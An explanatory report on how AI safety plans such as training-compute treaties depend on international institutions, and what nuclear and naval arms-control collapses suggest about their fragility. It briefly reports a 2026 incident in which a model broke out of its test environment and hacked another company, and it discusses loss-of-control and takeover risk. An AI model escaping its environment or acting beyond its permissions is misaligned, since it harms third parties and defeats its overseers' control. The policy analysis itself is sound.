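# Which AI safety strategies survive if international institutions and treaties break down

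## What does it mean for an AI safety plan to depend on international institutions?

Plans for making advanced artificial intelligence safe range from engineering work that one company could do alone to treaties that would need most of the world's governments. The treaty proposals rely on international institutions, which are standing bodies or sets of rules through which states cooperate, such as a treaty, a United Nations agency or a trade court. Many are multilateral, meaning that they put many states under common rules rather than just two. Some of the arms-control agreements used as models for these proposals have ended, which raises the question of which safety strategies would still protect people if international institutions broke down.

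A limit on the size of AI training runs is one example of a plan that depends on international institutions. Developers train a model by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and the number of calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty around such a limit for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what was used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored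 facility. The United States and China would lead the coalition and check each other's compliance.

The agreement depends on verification. A satellite can find a large data centre, but it can't show whether the chips inside are serving an existing model to customers or training a forbidden one. Scher and colleagues therefore expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips, at least at first. If one of the two governments turned the inspectors away, the 10²⁴ limit would still be in the text, but neither side could tell whether the other was keeping to it, and all the chips would still be there. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving the chips intact allows little time to stop a breakout, in which a party leaves or breaks an agreement and rushes to build the forbidden capability. They estimate that if the parties had scrapped the chips and the factories, a defector might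 need a decade or more to rebuild. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) already describes the AI safety talks that came out of the May 2026 US-China summit as vulnerable to concerns over access and verification.

### The dangers, and why they cross borders

Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. A model's behaviour emerges from automated training, not line-by-line programming, and nobody can tell by inspecting the finished model how it will act in a situation unlike those it trained on. The extreme case is loss of control, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this. 80,000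 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* recounts a 2026 incident in which a model broke out of its test environment and hacked a separate company.

It is still very unclear how likely the worst outcome is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of something as bad as human extinction if developers build AI that outperforms people at every task.

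Misuse, the more familiar danger, means people using AI to break into computer systems or make biological weapons. It crosses borders most easily through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall such a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model. Even a country that regulates its own companies perfectly is therefore still exposed to models published elsewhere.

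A race between states makes both of the other dangers worse. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that racing leaves developers less able to be cautious, do the necessary safety research or notice signs of danger. A developer's lead over its nearest rival limits how long it can slow down before being overtaken, and these leads are short. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China paused together without global enforcement, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. The fear of falling behind grows if either side expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems make very fast progress by doing the research that improves AI, because a lead of a few months could then become decisive.

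### Three kinds of support and five ways to lose them

Most obviously, a safety plan can depend on treaties and the agencies that run them. States make promises, and an agency such as the International Atomic Energy Agency provides verification, which means checking that states keep those promises. States also monitor each other through national technical means, which are their own tools, such as satellites, that need no inspectors on the ground. Some proposals rely almost entirely on universal bodies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a framework centered on the United Nations, but notes that bilateral and bloc arrangements are already weakening the common rules such a framework would need.

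AI safety plans also depend, less visibly, on trade and supply chains. AI runs on compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run models, and very few firms make the chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) names TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China as examples. This concentration makes it practical to count new chips and gives force to export controls, which are a government's bans or licence requirements on selling listed goods or technology abroad. Barnett and Scher warn that other countries may eventually build their own chip production. That would remove this means of control without breaking any agreement, because no state ever promised to keep the industry concentrated for the sake of AI safety.

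Of the institutions that international plans depend on, courts are the easiest to overlook. Rule of law means that governments and companies are bound by published rules that independent courts enforce. Scher and colleagues want employees to report secret training runs, so their draft forbids retaliation against them and voids any confidentiality contract that would silence them. But they also note that nuclear inspection has no such protection of its own, so an informant is safe only if the informant's own state has laws that provide it. A global treaty can therefore depend on domestic courts. Where no court can compel a state, the parties need a self-enforcing agreement, which each party keeps because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

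Any of these can fail in several ways. Most plainly, a state can announce that it is leaving, as North Korea did with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A treaty can also expire without anyone deciding to end it. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

Paralysis means the institution still exists but cannot act. Scher and colleagues' draft could allow this. A challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could presumably block a visit to its own territory. Cheating is a breach by a state that stays in the agreement, and the draft's commentary mentions North Korea's undeclared plutonium and Iran's undeclared enrichment. Replacement happens when a rival body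 draws members and authority away. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists China's ambition to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance as one of the season's trends.

These failures differ most in how much warning the parties get. Everyone knows a treaty's expiry date years ahead, but a party that cheats gives no notice, and the others may keep complying for years in the belief that they are protected.

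### Four questions

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) makes the case that any viable policy must work when only some states take part, when the world has split into blocs and when a crisis slows everything down. That seems right as a demand, but it doesn't tell anyone how to examine a particular plan. Four questions, which come from no single author, serve as the yardstick from here on:

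1. What outside support does the plan need, and does it need that support to start, to run or to enforce its rules?
2. What protection remains the day after the support fails?
3. Is the world then worse off than if the plan had never begun?
4. Can anyone rebuild the plan?

Some AI safety plans need international institutions only to get started, while others need them to keep working. If two governments agree to pool their safety research and then fall out, both keep what they learned. A limit on AI training, however, needs inspectors for as long as it is in force. Ideally, a plan would degrade gracefully, meaning that its protection would decline gradually as its supports failed instead of disappearing all at once.

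A safety plan that fails can leave the world better or worse off than having no plan. If a treaty pauses AI training while chip factories keep running, and the treaty then collapses, the race restarts with more compute than it had when it stopped. But the safety research done during the pause is still available afterwards. Which effect is larger depends on the plan.

The longer an AI agreement has lapsed, the harder it is to rebuild. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that trend held, governments that revived a training limit after a two-year lapse would have to set it at about a ninth of its old level to hold back the same capabilities, and find and monitor correspondingly smaller clusters of chips.

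### Why hidden conditions matter

Some authors state their assumptions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) opens by assuming "substantial political will" for cooperation, so readers who doubt that assumption can give the plan less weight. Other assumptions are harder to see. Supporters of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 proposal for a verified US-China slowdown, present its inspections as needing no trust between the parties. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that each government would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the bodies that settle disputes and the other government's initial declaration of its chips, and trust that government not to use inspections for spying.

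Conditions add up faster than intuition suggests. At least eight can be found in Scher and colleagues' draft:

- The United States and China both join.
- Intelligence and police agencies find the existing chips.
- Chip-making stays in few enough hands to track new ones.
- Inspectors keep their access.
- The Executive Council can agree when it has to.
- The ban on certain kinds of AI research holds.
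- Other states join, or the coalition holds them back.
- Dangerous AI goes on needing large amounts of compute.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 90% chance of holding and that they are independent, so that one failing makes no other more likely to fail. The chance that all eight hold is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

A plan that depends on eight conditions will probably fail even if each condition is likely to be met. For the whole plan to have a 90% chance of success, each condition would need a nearly 99% chance of being met.

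If a plan needs only one of its parts to work, adding independent parts makes it more likely to succeed. Three independent protections that each have a 50% chance of working will all fail 12.5% of the time (0.5³ = 0.125), so at least one will work 87.5% of the time.

Both calculations are weak because they assume that failures are independent. A war over Taiwan would disrupt the inspections, the chip supply and the council at the same time. If the eight conditions always held or failed together, the plan that needs all of them would succeed 90% of the time instead of 43%. The plan with three backups would do worse, because backups that always fail together amount to a single backup, and its chance of success would drop from 87.5% to 50%. Assessing a strategy therefore requires checking what each fallback depends on as well as counting the fallbacks.

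Real plans mix the two patterns, and the 43% is not an estimate for this treaty. Scher and colleagues back up the inspectors with independent American and Chinese intelligence work. If a state or anyone else tries to build superintelligence anyway, their draft allows escalation from sanctions to sabotage and military strikes.

### Two existing ways of sorting plans

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts by political will, and by the time that will buys. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, with AI advancing slowly under control. In Plan B the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Plan C has only a leading company willing to spend its own lead of two to nine months, after which it hands the work over to AI systems in what may be a "janky" fashion. Under Plan D a small team inside a company does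 what it can with limited computing power. Plan E is the near-absence of any effort, where the useful thing to do is to raise political will. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, yet concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D. (The AI 2040 proposal also has "Plan A" in its title, but it is a separate and much more detailed document.)

The percentages are one researcher's judgement, but the ordering is still useful because it runs from the plan that needs the most cooperation from other states to those that need none. The 7% estimate assumes a lasting agreement, and none of the plans covers a world where political will fades and the agreement collapses in its fourth year. There is no strong reason to think such a world would drop to Plan B or C, since the leading country may have given up its lead in the meantime.

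Barnett and Scher sort scenarios by what governments do. In "Off Switch and Halt", states build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually use them to halt it, perhaps for decades. In the "US National Project", the US government races to build superintelligence first, then uses it to control AI development worldwide. "Light-Touch" is roughly the world of 2025, where private companies lead and governments intervene little. In "Threat of Sabotage", great powers keep each other's AI below a danger threshold by threatening to sabotage any project that crosses it, which is close to what others call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario on the risks of loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and "lock-in", meaning a lasting bad order such as a stable global dictatorship.

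| Scenario (ratings by Barnett and Scher) | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and openly favour the halt, and the ratings are their own. They also seem to assume that the halt holds when they give the top row good marks. They list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the scenario, but the table has no column for a halt that starts and then breaks down.

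Their descriptions show that a plan can need little from other states and still be hard to carry out. The US National Project needs no treaty, but it requires America to keep a substantial lead, avoid sabotage, stop the technology from spreading, control an intelligence explosion and then turn technical superiority into stable control of the world. Barnett and Scher consider every one of these highly uncertain. Threat of Sabotage may need more cooperation than it appears to, because each side would have to see into the other's projects well enough to strike in time. Barnett and Scher suspect that this could take so much coordination that the arrangement would end up resembling the off switch.

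Barnett and Scher raise the possibility of a minimal off switch that works only inside the United States. They also raise the possibility that the United States could halt on its own and use its lead time to negotiate a wider halt. If those talks failed, it would still have the domestic switch, though by their reasoning a halt in one country would not stay stable for long.

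## How far have international institutions broken down?

As of December 2026, most of the international institutions that an AI safety plan might use still existed, but some could no longer settle disputes between major powers. The United States was rejecting global rules for AI while other governments were setting up new bodies to discuss them.

### The American withdrawals

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international bodies. In *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, the White House counted 31 United Nations bodies and 35 others, and accused them of advancing "globalist agendas", wasting money or achieving little.

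None of the 66 entries on the US withdrawal list, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), is an AI body. The closest are the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their computer security. Two other entries could matter to a future AI treaty. States use the UN Register of Conventional Arms to report the weapons they buy and sell abroad, a modest example of the openness such a treaty would need. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, is an obvious model for a scientific body on AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Telecommunication Union are not on the list.

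In a separate exit, the United States is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, on 31 December 2026. This is the exit that affects AI most directly. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics as the first widely adopted global standard on the subject.

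*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals from formal international organisations worldwide between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. It defines these as treaty-based bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. The United States belongs to about 90 of them, but only a handful are on Trump's list of 66 exits, so the list can't be equated with the more than 18 years of withdrawals that 66 would represent at that rate. The UN University, which published the brief, is also on the list. The brief concludes that withdrawals are not increasing, but its data stop in 2022 and can't show much about the past two years.

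They also found that about half of the countries that leave an organisation come back. The United States has already left and rejoined UNESCO twice, after absences of 20 years and five years. Such gaps may be tolerable for an education agency, but a limit on AI training would be badly out of date by the time a country returned.

### A trade court with no judges

The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes between governments, shows how an institution can stop working without any member country leaving. It has seven seats and needs three judges to hear a case. American administrations of both parties blocked new appointments, arguing that the body had exceeded its powers, and in December 2019 it dropped below three judges. The last judge's term ended in November 2020.

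Lower panels at the World Trade Organization still hear cases, but their rulings aren't binding while an appeal is pending. A losing government can therefore block a ruling by appealing to the organization's appeals court, which cannot hear cases. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void". Indonesia did it in 2022 after losing a case over its ban on nickel ore exports, and the United States did it in 2023 after losing several over steel and aluminium tariffs.

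The European Union, China, Japan and others have worked around the problem by agreeing to take appeals among themselves to arbitration. The United States has not joined them, so no final ruling is available in a case it wants to block. That matters for AI because trade penalties are one of the few ways to punish a state for breaking an agreement without using force. A government that wanted to contest such penalties, or another country's ban on chip sales, could not count on a binding judgment about whether they were lawful.

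Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, proposes measuring whether an institution is alive by what it does. For a court, Gray notes, the right measure may be the number of cases it resolves. The WTO's Appellate Body now resolves none, but the WTO still holds meetings and most trade continues under its rules.

### How safety faded from the AI summits

Governments have discussed the dangers of advanced AI at a series of summits but have never had a standing body to deal with them. The first summit was in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of possible catastrophic harm. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

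Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, reports that the February 2025 summit in Paris, now called the AI Action Summit, shifted its focus to economic opportunity and ended with more than $100 billion in investment pledges. Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety", and both the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was called the AI Impact Summit.

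The Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies moved the same way. In 2023 they asked developers, in a voluntary code of conduct, to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. Kraus points out that the word "safety" does not appear in their 2025 statement on AI. A text can address a danger without using that word, but the statement also leaves out deepfake fraud and AI-assisted biological weapons. It mainly discusses the strain on power grids and the risk that some people will miss out on the technology.

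Other changes are harder to interpret. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped its work on bias. The United States also renamed its institute and gave it the added task of guarding American companies against burdensome foreign rules. Yet several national institutes kept testing models together. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, AI companies pledged to protect elections from AI deception, but the pledge expired at the end of that year and the 2025 conference did not produce a new one.

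Kraus gives the Trump administration much, but not all, of the responsibility. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding European rules for general-purpose AI models in late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election. France had proposed covering those models 18 months earlier. In between, the French company Mistral raised €105 million to build them, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, warned that the rules could kill the company. If commercial hopes changed French policy that quickly, a new American president would probably not be enough to revive the Bletchley agenda.

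On 19 November 2026, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). He called the technology almost entirely good, with some bad elements. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) also reports that he accepted that the risks need careful management. At the same meeting, the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, called for AI to remain under human control, as Euronews reported in *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

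Trump rejected worldwide rules, but not every agreement. His reported remarks do not rule out the safety talks between Washington and Beijing, which do not need a global regulator.

### What governments built in the same year

The United Nations now has two AI institutions, which the General Assembly created by resolution in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of experts that assesses evidence for governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel released a preliminary report there on AI's risks and benefits, including evidence of human rights violations and growing harm to children. Secretary-General António Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a fund, a network to help countries build AI skills and an initiative on environmental transparency.

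Hickok and colleagues see these developments as a growing international convergence on AI governance. They work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had proposed an international panel, and they published eight days before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, which is hard to reconcile with convergence. Even if the new bodies succeed, they have no power to limit a training run or enter a data centre. They could still be useful to a later treaty, because governments that disagree about what a model can do will struggle to agree on what to forbid.

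The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, started in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 countries, about 15% of the UN's membership. It is too early to tell whether it will compete with the UN's work or feed into it. Chinese institutions have supported both the UN's work and the new organisation. For example, the World Internet Conference, the China-based body behind the UN-centred proposal in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, also listed the new organisation among China's contributions to AI governance.

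The most surprising progress was on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. On 21 November 2026, two days after Trump's speech, governments in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for these weapons after 13 years of discussion. Experts now have two years to produce a text, but the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had wanted a five-year process leading to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks concern how militaries use AI, so even a strong treaty would not restrict the training of frontier models. Still, they are evidence that the United States will accept a multilateral process on AI when it does not have to promise a binding result.

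### How international organisations end

Political scientists' findings on the long-term survival of international organisations at first sight conflict. Gray writes that organisations "very rarely die outright". *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) cites Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's finding that more than a third have died.

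The larger figure comes from 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23 years. This count uses a broad definition, which includes organisations whose members dissolved them, let their treaty expire, merged them or replaced them, as well as those that showed no activity for ten years. In 101 of the 218 cases, the organisation had a successor or had merged with another body, so at least some of its work probably continued. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found that major organisations dissolve at considerably lower rates than minor ones, and identified only 21 major organisations that had died since 1815.

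The pattern of deaths is more worrying for AI than the total. Deaths rose sharply around the two world wars and again at the end of the Cold War. Technical and scientific organisations were the least likely to die, and young organisations were more likely to die than old ones. Security organisations were the most likely to disappear without a successor. An agency that policed AI training would be young and concerned with security. A scientific panel looks safer, but the evidence applies to it only loosely because the 561 organisations do not include bodies that the UN or another organisation set up.

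Survival is also a low bar. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and sorted them, year by year, into three groups:

| Condition | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | Meets at least once a year, and members trade at least as much as expected | about 52% |
| Zombie | Still operates, but members trade less than expected | about 38% |
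| Dead | Inactive, or missing from the standard yearbook of international organisations | about 10% |

Gray estimated expected trade mainly from the size of the members' economies and the distance between them. The test is rough because countries may trade little for reasons that no secretariat could fix, and the sample contains no security bodies or courts. The zombie share is therefore a poor guide to how an AI agency would fare, but it shows that a list of existing organisations can be misleading. Organisations were more often alive when their staff had real authority and when the headquarters was in a city where skilled people wanted to live. Designers of an AI inspectorate could use both findings.

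Idle organisations can still be useful because, as Gray notes in the 2026 brief, they cheaply preserve legal authority and institutional memory, which lets members revive them later. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade group, went 18 years without a full meeting and then held one in 2012. Restarting a dormant AI treaty with inspection rules already written would be quicker than negotiating a new one, though its technical limits would need rewriting.

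Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied 532 organisations and found that withdrawals in general did not make an organisation more likely to die, but departures by founding members did. Departures by economically powerful states were associated with survival, apparently because the shock led to reforms, the remaining members drew together or the state later returned. The United States is often both a founder and the richest member, so the two findings imply opposite effects when it leaves. Even if an AI agency survived an American exit, it could be of little use, since much of the most advanced AI development would then be outside its reach.

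### Collapse, paralysis or rival blocs

Outside nuclear arms control, formal international organisations have mostly survived, and governments created several new AI forums within a single year. Parts of nuclear arms control have collapsed, including New START, which has expired.

So far the United States has been pulling back from common rules while much of the world, including its allies, carries on with them. The European Union and China share an arbitration system for trade appeals, Britain and China have held an AI dialogue, and all the major powers took part in the weapons talks. The world may yet divide into rival blocs, and the China-led organisation and the contrast between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen are signs of that.

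The evidence best fits paralysis, at least in the institutions meant to bind powerful states. Any government can block a trade court ruling against it. The new UN bodies can publish and hold meetings but cannot force anyone to act. The weapons talks moved forward only because negotiators postponed deciding whether an agreement would be legally binding.

Which AI safety plans look fragile depends on whether the breakdown is described as a general collapse or a split into blocs. A general collapse would threaten nearly all of them, including plans that rely only on ordinary trade in chips and common technical standards. If the world split into blocs, some developers would evade a worldwide limit on training by moving to another bloc, but a bargain between the two leading states might still cover most of the world's compute.

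Paralysis does narrower damage. It endangers any plan that requires an international body to overrule the United States or China, such as by ordering an inspection that one of them opposes. It does much less harm to shared research, scientific assessments or deals that two governments enforce themselves. It can also be reversed quickly. The WTO's members, for example, could restart their court by appointing judges. But paralysis can go unnoticed. A paralysed AI agency could keep holding meetings and collecting routine reports for years, and its members might discover the problem only when they asked it to act against a violation.

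## What remains when an arms-control treaty ends?

The breakdown of international institutions has gone furthest in nuclear arms control. Three nuclear agreements and one on warships held back weapons programmes for years before each ended in a different way. Some restraint outlasted all four, for reasons that apply only partly to AI.

### New START

New START took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers in total, including those not in use. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the limit on total launchers was meant to prevent breakout, because a country with hundreds of spare launchers could load them soon after leaving the treaty.

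Satellites can count missile silos, submarines and bombers, but one missile can carry several warheads hidden under its nose cone. The two governments therefore exchanged figures twice a year, notified each other of changes and sent inspectors to look at individual missiles. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) records that they completed 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications.

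Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty over American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and then the United States did the same. Isachenkov (2023), in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*, reported that a Russian diplomat said missile-test notices would stop too. Moscow then clarified that it would keep announcing long-range missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement required.

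The United States could still rule out a large Russian breach of the limits, but not a small one. The State Department had high confidence that Russia did not exceed the limits on a large scale in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists notes that this judgement came from national technical means.

The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification. Accounts of the American answer differ. Lewis (2026) writes in *The 700 Club* that Washington never formally replied, while Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that a senior State Department official rejected the offer after the treaty expired. In *(Just Like)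 New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss press reports of a handshake deal to stay within the limits for six months while the two sides talked. The reported deal had no verification or agreed definitions, so each side could decide for itself which weapons counted.

The six months ended without talks. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), published on the day they ended, describes two countries with no arms control or dialogue between them. In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found no negotiations under way. Russia still says it will keep to the limits as long as the United States does.

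It is hard to tell how the arsenals have changed since. The last official Russian figure, from September 2022, was 1,549 deployed warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimated about 1,796 in March 2026, but their figure is higher mostly because they count weapons stored at bomber bases, whereas the treaty counted one warhead per bomber. Their figures for missiles alone total roughly 1,596, slightly over the treaty's limit of 1,550, yet they judge that Russia appears to have stayed within the limits. An outside estimate isn't precise to 50 warheads, and the data exchange that could have settled the question has ended.

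Within a week of the treaty's expiry, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the US government was considering a larger force. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026) reported that the United States tested a land-based missile with two warheads in March. Its deployed land-based missiles carry one each. Congress has provided $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the navy had disabled to comply with the treaty. None of this proves that either country has deployed more warheads. If both loaded as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation of American Scientists considers that highly unlikely.

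### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The two sides destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors watched the destruction and monitored one missile factory in each country, but the treaty allowed inspections for only 13 years. After 2001 the ban remained in force, but the parties verified it only by national technical means, such as satellites.

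The dispute that ended the treaty began under those conditions. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Washington later identified as the 9M729. American intelligence officials eventually said they thought Russia had hidden the violation by testing the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships, and then at short range from a mobile one. Each test looked legal on its own. Russia denied the charge, said the missile's range was 480 kilometres and made its own accusations about American launchers in Europe. No inspectorate or court had the power to settle the dispute.

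The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019, partly because China had never joined and had built many missiles of the banned kind. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have prohibited. The first American launcher of this type to go abroad reached the Philippines in April 2024. Russia had promised not to deploy such missiles as long as the United States didn't, but it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024 and formally dropped its promise in August 2025. It has since stationed the Oreshnik in Belarus (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). In early 2026, debris in Ukraine confirmed that Russia had also used the 9M729 there.

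### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran's 2015 agreement with six powers and the European Union limited a nuclear programme that had not yet produced a bomb. Natural uranium contains 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while uranium for weapons generally contains about 90%. The deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67% and its stockpile at 300 kilograms, which lengthened the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had cameras, electronic seals and daily access to the enrichment plants, and it could monitor the workshops that made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

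President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Iran stayed within the deal's limits for about another year. It then exceeded them in stages, and said it would reverse these steps if sanctions relief returned.

| Date | What Iran did |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Exceeded the stockpile and 3.67% limits |
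| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% |
| February 2021 | Ended the extra inspections that the deal had added |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60% |
| June 2022 | Removed 27 IAEA cameras |
| June 2025 | Held about 441 kg at 60%, and a total stockpile nearly 50 times the cap |

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which by the agency's rule of thumb would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency could still estimate the stockpile because Iran also belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave inspectors basic access to declared nuclear sites after the monitoring arrangements of the 2015 nuclear deal had lapsed. But inspectors could no longer monitor the centrifuge workshops, and could not work out how many centrifuges Iran had made.

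Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and by the end of the year inspectors had not returned to the bombed enrichment plants or confirmed where the 441 kilograms were. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the deal to restore UN sanctions, a step that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions. In 2026 Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judged that American and Israeli efforts to destroy the programme or coerce Iran into giving it up had not so far succeeded.

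The 2015 deal held back Iran's nuclear program for several years, but Iran afterward had more capable centrifuges and engineers who knew how to enrich uranium to 60%. Bombing can destroy the centrifuges but not that knowledge, so returning to the 2015 terms would be less valuable than the original deal was.

### The naval treaties

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building battleships for ten years and to limit their fleets to a ratio of roughly 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. A new battleship could displace no more than 35,000 tons. A second treaty, in 1930, extended the pause and added limits on smaller warships for the three largest navies.

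Money had a lot to do with the timing. Britain was deep in debt from the First World War, Congress did not want to pay for the fleet the US Navy had planned, and Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. American codebreakers also read the Japanese delegates' instructions and learned that Japan would accept the lower ratio if pressed.

Without inspectors, the governments relied on telling each other the size of each new battleship, reading each other's published budgets and sending naval attachés to look around. A battleship took years to build in a known shipyard, so this was enough to catch an extra ship, though not an overweight one. Several Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded their permitted tonnage.

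Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the treaty's limits lapsed two years later. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could. Both were designed to the old 35,000-ton limit, because Britain, France and the United States had kept it in a successor treaty without Japan. Ten months later Japan began building the *Yamato*, of about 64,000 tons, hidden behind screens. Its designers had started work in 1934, while the Washington treaty still applied. The three countries in the successor treaty raised their limit to 45,000 tons in 1938, and in 1940 Congress voted to expand the US Navy by about 70%.

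### What went first, and what stayed

On-site inspection was the first part of New START to stop, and the INF inspections ended 18 years before the treaty did. Iran first broke the nuclear deal's stockpile and enrichment limits, but it ended the deal's extra inspections two months before it began enriching uranium to 60%. Each inspection needs the host's consent, so inspection is the easiest part of a treaty to withdraw in a dispute, and withdrawing it hurts the other side immediately without adding any weapons. Data exchange is almost as vulnerable.

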